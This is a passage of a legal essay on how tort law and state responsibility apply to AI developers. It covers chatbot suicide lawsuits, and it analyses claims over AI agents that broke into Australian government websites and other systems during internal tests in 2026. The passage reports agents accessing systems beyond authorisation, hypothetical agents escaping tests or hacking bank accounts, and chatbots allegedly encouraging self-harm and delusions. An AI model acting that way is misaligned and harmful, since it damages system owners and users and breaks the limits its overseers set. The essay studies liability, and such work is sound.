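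Lord Diplock called the first step inductive and the second deductive, and he admitted that filling a gap is a policy decision. In earlier cases, prisons had owed a duty to prisoners attacked by other prisoners, but those prisons had custody of both the attacker and the victim, while the yacht company was in nobody's custody. He still extended the duty to the company, but limited it to owners of nearby property that the boys were likely to steal or damage while getting away.

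Lord Reid deduced the same result from Lord Atkin's principle, which he thought should apply unless there was a good reason to exclude it. This approach requires the defendant to justify an exception, instead of requiring the claimant to justify a new duty as Lord Diplock's does.

### The Caparo test and its correction

In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares in an electronics firm after reading its audited accounts, which were badly wrong. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed investors no duty, because the law requires audits to help shareholders supervise a company, not to help people decide whether to buy its shares. Lord Bridge said that a duty requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship (proximity), and a situation in which it is "fair, just and reasonable" to impose one.

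Lawyers came to treat this as a test for every negligence claim, but it was a poor one because a judge can use "fair, just and reasonable" to reach almost any result. Lord Bridge himself had called such phrases little more than convenient labels and preferred to develop the law gradually, by analogy with decided cases.

In *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the UK Supreme Court corrected the mistake of applying the *Caparo* test to every negligence claim. Police officers arresting a suspected drug dealer on a busy street had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, who was 76. Lord Reed held that her claim didn't need to pass the test, since the police, like everyone else, must take care not to injure people by their own actions. He said courts should not ask whether a duty would be fair unless the case is new, and even then they should start from the closest existing cases.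 He also distinguished causing harm from failing to protect someone against harm from another source, since there is usually no duty to protect.

A person injured by AI would therefore want to present her claim as an ordinary case of a company carelessly hurting someone. The developer would answer that general-purpose AI is new, or that the company merely failed to stop someone else from causing the harm.

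### From car wheels to a general rule

American judges had recognised such a duty earlier, in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). A car collapsed because one of its wheels had defective wooden spokes. The driver had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo relied on New York cases about mislabelled poison, a scaffold and a coffee urn. He concluded that a manufacturer owes a duty of care for any product that will probably endanger life if made carelessly, as long as the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without further tests. Lord Atkin later cited the judgment with approval.

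*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) extended the duty of care to a third party. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him briefly and released him, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient can create a duty to use reasonable care to protect the patient's intended victim.

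The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the common law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 7 of the *Restatement (Third)* on physical and emotional harm, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care". Judges may make exceptions only for a whole class of cases, and must state the principle or policy behind them. Someone who didn't create the risk generally has no duty unless there is a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*.

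Section 7 also removes foreseeability from the decision about duty and leaves the jury to consider it when deciding whether the defendant was careless. Iowa's Supreme Court adopted this approach in 2009, while Arizona's refused to adopt section 7 in 2018. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the state's judges weigh foreseeability and other factors when asked for an exception.

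On this approach, courts need not recognise a new duty for AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that American tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, already requires developers to take care towards everyone they foreseeably put at risk. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report that Ramakrishnan also worked on, warns developers that they face substantial liability if they skip leading safety practices. Both works add that nobody knows how courts will apply the duty in detail, and that states may differ.

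### When the victim is the user

Someone hurt by a chatbot she was using is in much the same position as May Donoghue. The developer meant the product for people like her, and she can't inspect a model any more than Donoghue could see into the bottle. But a chatbot does its harm through words, and American courts have been wary of such claims. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide and eating poisonous mushrooms. It held that product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A developer has a weaker excuse than that publisher, because it can test and adjust its own system, which composes the answers.

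*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became absorbed in Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, and died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company also argued that she had not alleged a "cognizable legal duty".

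Judge Anne Conway let the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability continue on 21 May 2025, but dismissed those for intentional infliction of emotional distress and those against Google's parent company, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports. She ruled on several points that matter to other developers:

- Garcia had properly alleged a duty to lessen the risk or take sufficient precautions, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This is close to Florida's existing rule for anyone who creates a foreseeable zone of risk, so the judge didn't need a special duty for AI.
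- The app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in its design, but not as far as they concerned the ideas it expressed.
- She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech.
- Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that it had helped build its technology into the app. A frontier AI developer whose model powers another company's chatbot could face a similar claim.

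Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes it as still an open question whether the chatbot was a product. That is hard to reconcile with the order, unless it means only that the ruling was preliminary. The case settled before any court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true.

The House of Lords also decided *Donoghue* and *Dorset Yacht* on unproved facts, but its decisions bound the courts below it, whereas Judge Conway's ruling binds no other judge. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope.

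The main case against a frontier AI developer is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes negligence and strict product liability claims over ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's failure to warn. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

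*Raine* is now one of the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which a judge ordered the courts to handle together in February. That order dealt only with procedure, and Mondaq's article from the same month says the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in *Raine*. The group was still growing in October, when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported a new suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from seizure medicine over about 25 days. They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firm limit but give less weight to the rule against medical advice.

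OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the strict product liability claims will probably fail, but the negligence claims could survive, because service providers also owe duties of care. OpenAI may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's content, but that argument is difficult because OpenAI's own system wrote the words. Social media companies have a better claim to that protection, yet on 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because the harm came from their platforms' design, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains. Meta expects to win on appeal.

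### When a user hurts a stranger

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court and hers sued in state court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both cases continue, partly because the question of whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others may be different from the question of whether it encouraged self-harm (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He didn't decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or Adams a duty.

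Adams's estate has the harder case on duty, because another person killed her. OpenAI relies on the same point in suits brought by victims of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families, who say that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), and that nobody should be liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

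Much will depend on which part of OpenAI's conduct the judge looks at. If OpenAI's fault was failing to warn the police about a user, the families must show a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*. If its fault was releasing a system that helps people plan shootings, OpenAI helped create the risk, so the ordinary duty of care applies. The second argument is weak if ChatGPT only supplied facts that the gunman could have found in a library, and much stronger if it encouraged him or gave him help he couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

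English courts make a similar distinction. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to the buildings next door. The cinema's owners owed the neighbours no duty to keep vandals out, because they had no reason to expect a fire. But in a 1935 case, a carrier was liable after its driver left two horses unattended in a busy street and a boy threw a stone at them, because the carrier had created a danger that a passer-by could easily set off.

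The developer whose model helped the gang shut down Southland's power grid would compare the model to the cinema, which was harmless until criminals got in. The dairy would compare it to the horses, especially if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could attack power grids. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many American courts would hear such a claim, partly because developers themselves acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. But foreseeability is flexible, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable crimes.

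A developer is in a worse legal position if it knew that a particular user was dangerous. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a woman's claim that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system closed his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and an employee restored it the next day. She says she reported him in November, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. Police arrested him in January. In April 2026 a judge issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing, but did not rule on whether OpenAI owed a duty of care. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge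 Says*).

If her allegations are true, this is the best case so far for extending *Tarasoff*. OpenAI isn't a therapist and can't study each of its millions of users as a psychologist studies a patient. But the victim had identified herself, and OpenAI could have closed the account without revealing anything private. A duty to act on a specific and credible warning would be much easier to justify than a duty to detect every dangerous user.

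### When the system acts without instructions

If a developer's agents escape from a test and damage computers in Southland, no criminal's act intervenes between the developer's conduct and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give two examples of a system causing harm that nobody asked for. In one, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, but the worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines. In the other, a user tells a released model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. They think the developer could plausibly be liable in both cases if it had been careless.

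*Dorset Yacht* is the closest precedent for an AI system's escape. Like the borstal officers in that case, the developer controls something that can act in ways nobody ordered, and it can take precautions that outsiders can't. The argument for a duty is arguably stronger against the developer than against the officers, because the developer built the system and chose to run the test.

The developer can't avoid liability simply because it didn't predict exactly what the agents would do. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. A developer that knows its agents can break into computers should likewise foresee damage to computers, even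 if it can't explain how the agents got in. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, also bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

It is harder to say who is close enough to the developer to be owed a duty. Lord Diplock limited the officers' duty to people with property nearby, but an AI agent on the internet can reach almost any connected computer. A judge could replace physical distance with another test, such as whether the victim's systems were among the agents' likely targets. She might instead decide that a company whose activity can reach anyone owes a duty to everyone. Lord Diplock's method leaves this choice to the judge.

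Living abroad doesn't by itself prevent a claim. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a British mining company in London over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case continue, holding that the villagers had an arguable claim under ordinary negligence principles. The parties later settled.

### Lost income

The dairy's spoiled milk is damage to its property, but the sales it lost while the power was off are purely economic loss. As in the English case of the steel furnace and the severed cable, the dairy could probably recover only for the spoiled milk and the lost profit on it.

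American courts usually reach a similar result. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to protect them from purely economic loss, partly because the court saw no sensible way to limit liability once it allowed some of the claims. Claims by a hosting service's customers, who may be all over the world, would raise the same problem.

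Section 7 of the Restatement covers damage to tangible property, so a court would have to decide whether deleting data counts as damage to the disk that held it. A developer could therefore owe a duty to a hospital's patients but not to a company that lost only a database.

### Should judges wait for legislatures?

An AI developer can argue that recognising a new duty of care is too important a decision for judges and should be left to elected politicians. Legislatures can hold hearings, set clear standards in advance and weigh a technology's benefits to everyone, while a judge hears a dispute between one injured person and one company. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument. In 1990 the House of Lords refused to make local councils liable to owners for the cost of repairing defective houses, partly because Parliament had already passed a law on the subject.

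A court makes policy even when it refuses to recognise a duty, because the injured person then bears the loss. The argument for waiting for legislation is weaker when the claimant relies on a duty that already covers everyone. If a carmaker must take care not to kill pedestrians, an AI developer that wants an exemption from the same duty should have to persuade a legislature to create one.

Legislatures can also change a duty after courts recognise it. In 1985 California limited the duty in *Tarasoff* mainly to cases in which the patient had made a serious threat against an identifiable person. Its legislature has since created a new claim over chatbots through the Companion Chatbot Law. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that the parents of a 13-year-old girl are suing under that law and for negligence, alleging that she planned her suicide with Google's Gemini, though she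 did not attempt it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, by default, following a safety statute helps a defendant show it was careful but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

They prefer regulation to lawsuits if a country can have only one. Cases take years and mostly settle, so they produce few precedents. The threat of damages also does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. The companies most willing to release a model may also be the ones that most overestimate its safety.

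### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to training and deploying frontier models. In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, the developer may have taken every known precaution, in which case the victim gets nothing. Strict liability would give the developer a reason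 to consider whether to release the model at all.

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose each release of a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident and a 1 in 1 million chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, far more than the company could pay. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million per release. If courts added $100 million to the damages after each minor accident, the developer would expect to pay that $1 million per release before any catastrophe happened. But nobody knows the real probabilities. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has restricted awards that are many times larger than the compensation.

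Legislation could avoid some of these obstacles. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that the institute, an American campaign group, published in July. The bill would make developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers that release a model's weights would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its derivatives caused within five years of release. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them. The bill would keep existing negligence claims.

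The institute's best argument for strict liability is that the evidence of how a company trained and tested its model is inside the company. It also argues that we can't trust the most powerful companies to take reasonable care, but this is a weaker reason because negligence law already covers careless companies.

Critics can reply that AI developers don't receive most of the benefits of their work, such as better medicine, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful research. Van der Merwe and colleagues take this risk seriously, though they also see advantages in strict liability. They note that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually won't apply strict liability to a dangerous object once it has left its maker's control. A court could also disagree with Weil about whether frontier AI is in common use, because few companies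 train the models but many people use them.

Criminal misuse complicates the comparison with explosives that go off by accident, because criminals use a model deliberately. A deliberate crime doesn't always rule out strict liability, however. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court held the owners of an explosives storage site strictly liable after thieves blew it up to hide an earlier theft. But those explosives were still in storage, whereas a developer that has published its model's weights no longer controls the copies.

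The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability that covers much smaller harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage.

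The table shows how each system would treat the attack on Southland's power grid if its law applied there.

| | Negligence | Future of Life Institute's bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the victim prove about the developer or its model? | The developer was careless | The model caused catastrophic harm | The model was defective |
| How much harm is needed? | Any injury or property damage | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Any injury, or damage to private property or data |
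| Could a dead patient's family claim? | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Could the dairy claim for its milk? | Yes | Probably | No, because only individuals can claim |

The directive would help few people in Southland, because it applies only where the law of an EU country governs the claim. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims who sue in Europe for negligence therefore still depend on each country's rules.

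## How would claims over the 2026 AI agent intrusions be decided?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia could bring two claims. As a state, it could accuse the United States of failing to supervise OpenAI, and as the website's owner, it could sue OpenAI for negligence. It would probably lose the first claim, and even if it won the second, it would recover very little.

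### From June to September

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). The agent didn't have the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models.

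OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare intrusion at the time. In July its agents also broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform AI researchers use, and OpenAI began to review its earlier tests. Its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

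The email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor".

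Marles also described the agent's contacts with three other government websites as normal. By early October, however, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

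OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

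### Was it an American act?

Australia's simplest argument would be that the United States itself broke into the portal. Australia would have to show that OpenAI's conduct is attributable to the American government because OpenAI was acting for the state. The agent's own legal status doesn't matter here, because it was OpenAI's software.

OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and no law gave it governmental authority to run this test. The remaining basis for attributing the test to the United States is that OpenAI acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice set a high standard for control. The United States had financed, trained and armed Nicaraguan rebels, but the Court did not attribute the rebels' violations of the law of war to it, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations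 in which the violations happened. A government contract with OpenAI, or even a government investment, would therefore not be enough. Australia would need evidence that American officials directed this test, and there is no sign of any.

A state can also become responsible by adopting private conduct as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and kept it going, and the Court held that it had become an act of the Iranian state. The US government would have to endorse the Medicare intrusion in a similar way. Staying silent, or defending OpenAI as a valuable American company, wouldn't be enough.

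Attribution therefore fails, and Australia would have to rely on the prevention duty or the *Corfu Channel* rule, which concern the state's own failure to control private parties. It is doubtful that either covers this kind of digital harm. Even if one does, the facts would also make Australia's claim difficult.

### What Washington knew

OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion until August, so it can't have told the United States about it in June. Nobody has shown that American officials watched OpenAI's internal tests as closely as Albania watched the mined strait in *Corfu Channel*.

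Australia would do better to argue that the US government should have known about the general danger. On 2 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, the president signed the order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for review, so his government clearly thought these models needed scrutiny. It could also have asked what developers were letting unreleased agents do on the internet. But a government can know that a technology is risky without knowing that a research task about health spending will end in a break-in.

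After the Hugging Face intrusion, the home state could hardly say that it hadn't noticed the danger, because a foreign agency had. By 27 July the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, was already urging care with AI agents because of the intrusion, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). This argument would not help Australia with a claim over the Medicare intrusion, which happened earlier.

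KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry another OpenAI hack had affected the New South Wales government the week before. By then, both OpenAI and the US government had been on notice for over two months. A claim over that hack would therefore be stronger on knowledge than a claim over the earlier incidents, even if it were weaker on harm.

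If an American agency learned about the Medicare breach in August and kept quiet, Australia could also complain about the failure to warn it between August and September, as Britain did about the mines. That claim would depend on documents showing which officials OpenAI had told and when, and Australia wouldn't need to show that anyone had foreseen the intrusion.

### Was the harm significant?

Access to aggregate statistics and file names doesn't obviously amount to the real detrimental effect that the International Law Commission requires. American lawyers would also quote Australia's own ministers. In November Albanese said the incident's direct implications were "minor", though he added that it was still serious and that the consequences could be worse elsewhere (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

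Albanese's second point is the better basis for a claim. Australia could argue that the relevant danger was an American company releasing agents without the usual safeguards onto the internet, where they might have entered a hospital's systems instead. The prevention duty covers unlikely disasters as well as probable harm. Australia could also count the other organisations that OpenAI notified, since many small intrusions may be significant together. But most of those organisations have no connection with Australia, and the Court has often seemed to require actual harm before it finds a breach.

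### What would reasonable supervision have been?

A careful home state could have required developers to say when they planned to give an unreleased agent access to the internet, to monitor such agents, and to report break-ins promptly. These rules require no new science, and a government would have to do little more than pass a statute and pay some inspectors.

The American review was voluntary and concerned models about to be released to the public, so it might not have covered this test even if OpenAI had submitted every model it released. Fortune (2026), reporting on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked, found no US legislation that required the company to disclose such incidents. According to the same article, companies covered by the EU's AI Act must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two.

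Washington would answer that Australia hadn't required any of this either. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in September, "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026)). This answer has limited force, because only the home state can send inspectors to OpenAI. But Australia's lack of oversight does make it harder to argue that every reasonable government already had such rules in June 2026.

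Australia might receive no compensation even if the United States were found to have been careless. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia hadn't shown with enough certainty that proper efforts would have stopped it. Lawyers for the United States would similarly argue that Australia couldn't show that an inspection would have prevented the harm, because the inspector might not have asked about this test.

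### Did any government say the law had been broken?

Albanese directed his complaint at OpenAI. He expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At the UN General Assembly on 24 September he called the breach unacceptable and argued for standards. Three days earlier, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call, started by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of frontier AI models. He did not accuse the United States of breaking international law in any of these reported statements. In the German wiki case, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, so this too was treated as a matter between a regulator and a company.

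Governments also make legal claims in private, so Australia may have said more to Washington than it did in public. It also had reasons not to raise legal arguments, since the harm was small and the United States is its closest ally. Still, Australia was directly affected, knew the facts, and responded by asking for new standards. That is weak evidence that it didn't think an existing duty between states applied.

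### The barge and the formula

In the negligence claim, Australia would not have to prove what the US government knew. Assuming OpenAI owed Australia a duty of care, Australia would have to prove that OpenAI breached it.

The best-known way to think about breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, was holed, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time. Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended, and said it depended on three things:

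- the probability that the barge would break away (P);
- how serious the resulting loss would be (L);
- the burden of adequate precautions (B).

Under Judge Learned Hand's test, someone who skips a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). In United States v. Carroll Towing, Hand thought it was fair to expect an attendant aboard a barge during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and barges were constantly being moved about.

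Australian judges weigh much the same things. Statutes in most states require them to consider the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions, and the social value of the activity.

To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose that OpenAI's agents have a 10% chance each year of breaking into somebody's computers, and that break-ins cost victims an average of $50 million (most are cheap, but a few are very expensive). The expected loss is then $5 million a year.

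| Precaution | Extra cost per year | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss avoided | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor agents and stop any that break in | $2 million | Falls from 10% to 2% | $4 million | Yes |
| Also keep every agent off the internet | $30 million | Falls from 2% to zero | $1 million | No |

OpenAI has to take each precaution that costs less than the loss it avoids, but no others. If the average break-in cost only $1 million, monitoring would avoid $80,000 in losses a year, and skipping it wouldn't be careless on these figures.

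L is the loss a careful developer would have expected before the test, across everyone its agents might affect, rather than what Medicare actually lost. OpenAI therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the agent happened to find only statistics. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) notes that Medicare manages health data for over 27 million people. An agent that gets past restrictions in one place might also get past them where those data are kept.

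The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows the real numbers. Hand admitted in a 1949 case that, of the three factors, only the cost of care could ever be estimated, and often not even that. Here, at least one real cost figure is available. The week before the hearing in Sydney, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its past tests for incidents. That figure covers a huge backlog, so it doesn't show what live monitoring would have cost in June. The formula is most useful for making each side name a precaution and defend its cost.

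### What if nobody else did it?

OpenAI might argue that no developer was monitoring internal tests this closely in June 2026. Judges often learn what is practical from what an industry does, so this would help OpenAI if it were true, but it wouldn't decide the case.

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed a forecast that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

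The radios were cheap, reliable and already on sale, so Australia would have to show that monitoring was just as available in June. Kwon said that by October OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm that went off if they used the internet in ways they weren't meant to. If OpenAI could add this precaution within months, it could probably have added it earlier.

Australia would have trouble using this evidence, though. American courts generally don't admit later precautions as proof of earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. They do admit such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was. Parliamentary privilege stops Australian courts from drawing conclusions about fault from what Kwon told the inquiry, and under New South Wales law an apology doesn't count as an admission. Australia's lawyers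 would therefore need OpenAI's internal documents.

### Safety policies and statutes

Those documents would include OpenAI's safety policies. If a policy promised to keep test agents within certain limits, and staff ignored it, Australia could argue that OpenAI itself thought the limits were practical and worth the burden. But a policy doesn't set the standard of care. A company may promise more than reasonable care requires, and judges don't want to punish it for doing so. A weak policy doesn't protect a company either, for the reason Hand gave about radios.

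Breaking a statute can be stronger evidence of carelessness. In many American states, it proves carelessness almost automatically if the statute exists to protect people like the claimant from this kind of harm. Australia would struggle to find such a statute, because California's reporting rules centre on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the EU's rules protect people in the EU. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notifying anyone was voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

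OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Australia after its security team recorded the breach. That is nearly twice the 15 days that the EU allows for reporting a serious incident, according to Fortune. A judge could treat the EU deadline as evidence of how quickly a large developer can report such an incident.

Criminal law doesn't help for now. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes Marles saying the breach "definitely does raise questions" about whether anyone broke the law. But the federal police told the inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable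 steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. That wording is close to negligence, but the government doesn't plan to introduce its AI legislation until 2027.

### Would the precaution have worked?

Australia must also prove causation, which means showing that the harm wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had been careful. Monitoring that detects an intrusion only after an agent has opened the files doesn't stop the agent from opening them. The New South Wales hack happened despite the new monitoring, which let OpenAI tell the state government within 48 hours. To link carelessness to the intrusion itself, Australia would do better to argue that OpenAI should have given the agent the same safeguards as its public models, and then prove that those safeguards would have made it stop when the portal refused access.

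OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the weakness in its portal is a separate act of carelessness. From June to September, the agency didn't know about the weakness. If a criminal had used it in August, OpenAI's silence might have been a cause of the loss. But Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise, so the delay seems to have caused embarrassment rather than damage.

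OpenAI would blame Australia for part of any loss. The portal was an old system, and the government's defences missed the intrusion. *Carroll Towing* is a good precedent for this argument, because Hand reduced what the barge's owner could recover for the sinking. Australian courts can also reduce damages for a claimant's carelessness.

### What did Australia lose?

Damage is the weakest part of the negligence claim, because the agent injured nobody and apparently destroyed nothing. Australia did pay for an investigation, a task force and repairs. Its minister for government services also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform, but Australia couldn't expect OpenAI to pay for an upgrade that the old system needed anyway.

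The rest is mostly pure economic loss, which claimants can recover more easily under Australian law than under English law. In *Perre v. Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. The neighbours' crops were healthy, but they lost their best market because Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak. The High Court let the neighbours recover, partly because the company could have identified them and they could do nothing to protect themselves. Services Australia was easy to identify too, but it could have protected itself by fixing the portal.

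California looks less promising. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), its Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of emails through the company's system, because the emails had distracted staff but hadn't damaged the computers or slowed them down. Trespass is a different claim from negligence, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning about staff who spent weeks investigating a harmless test file.

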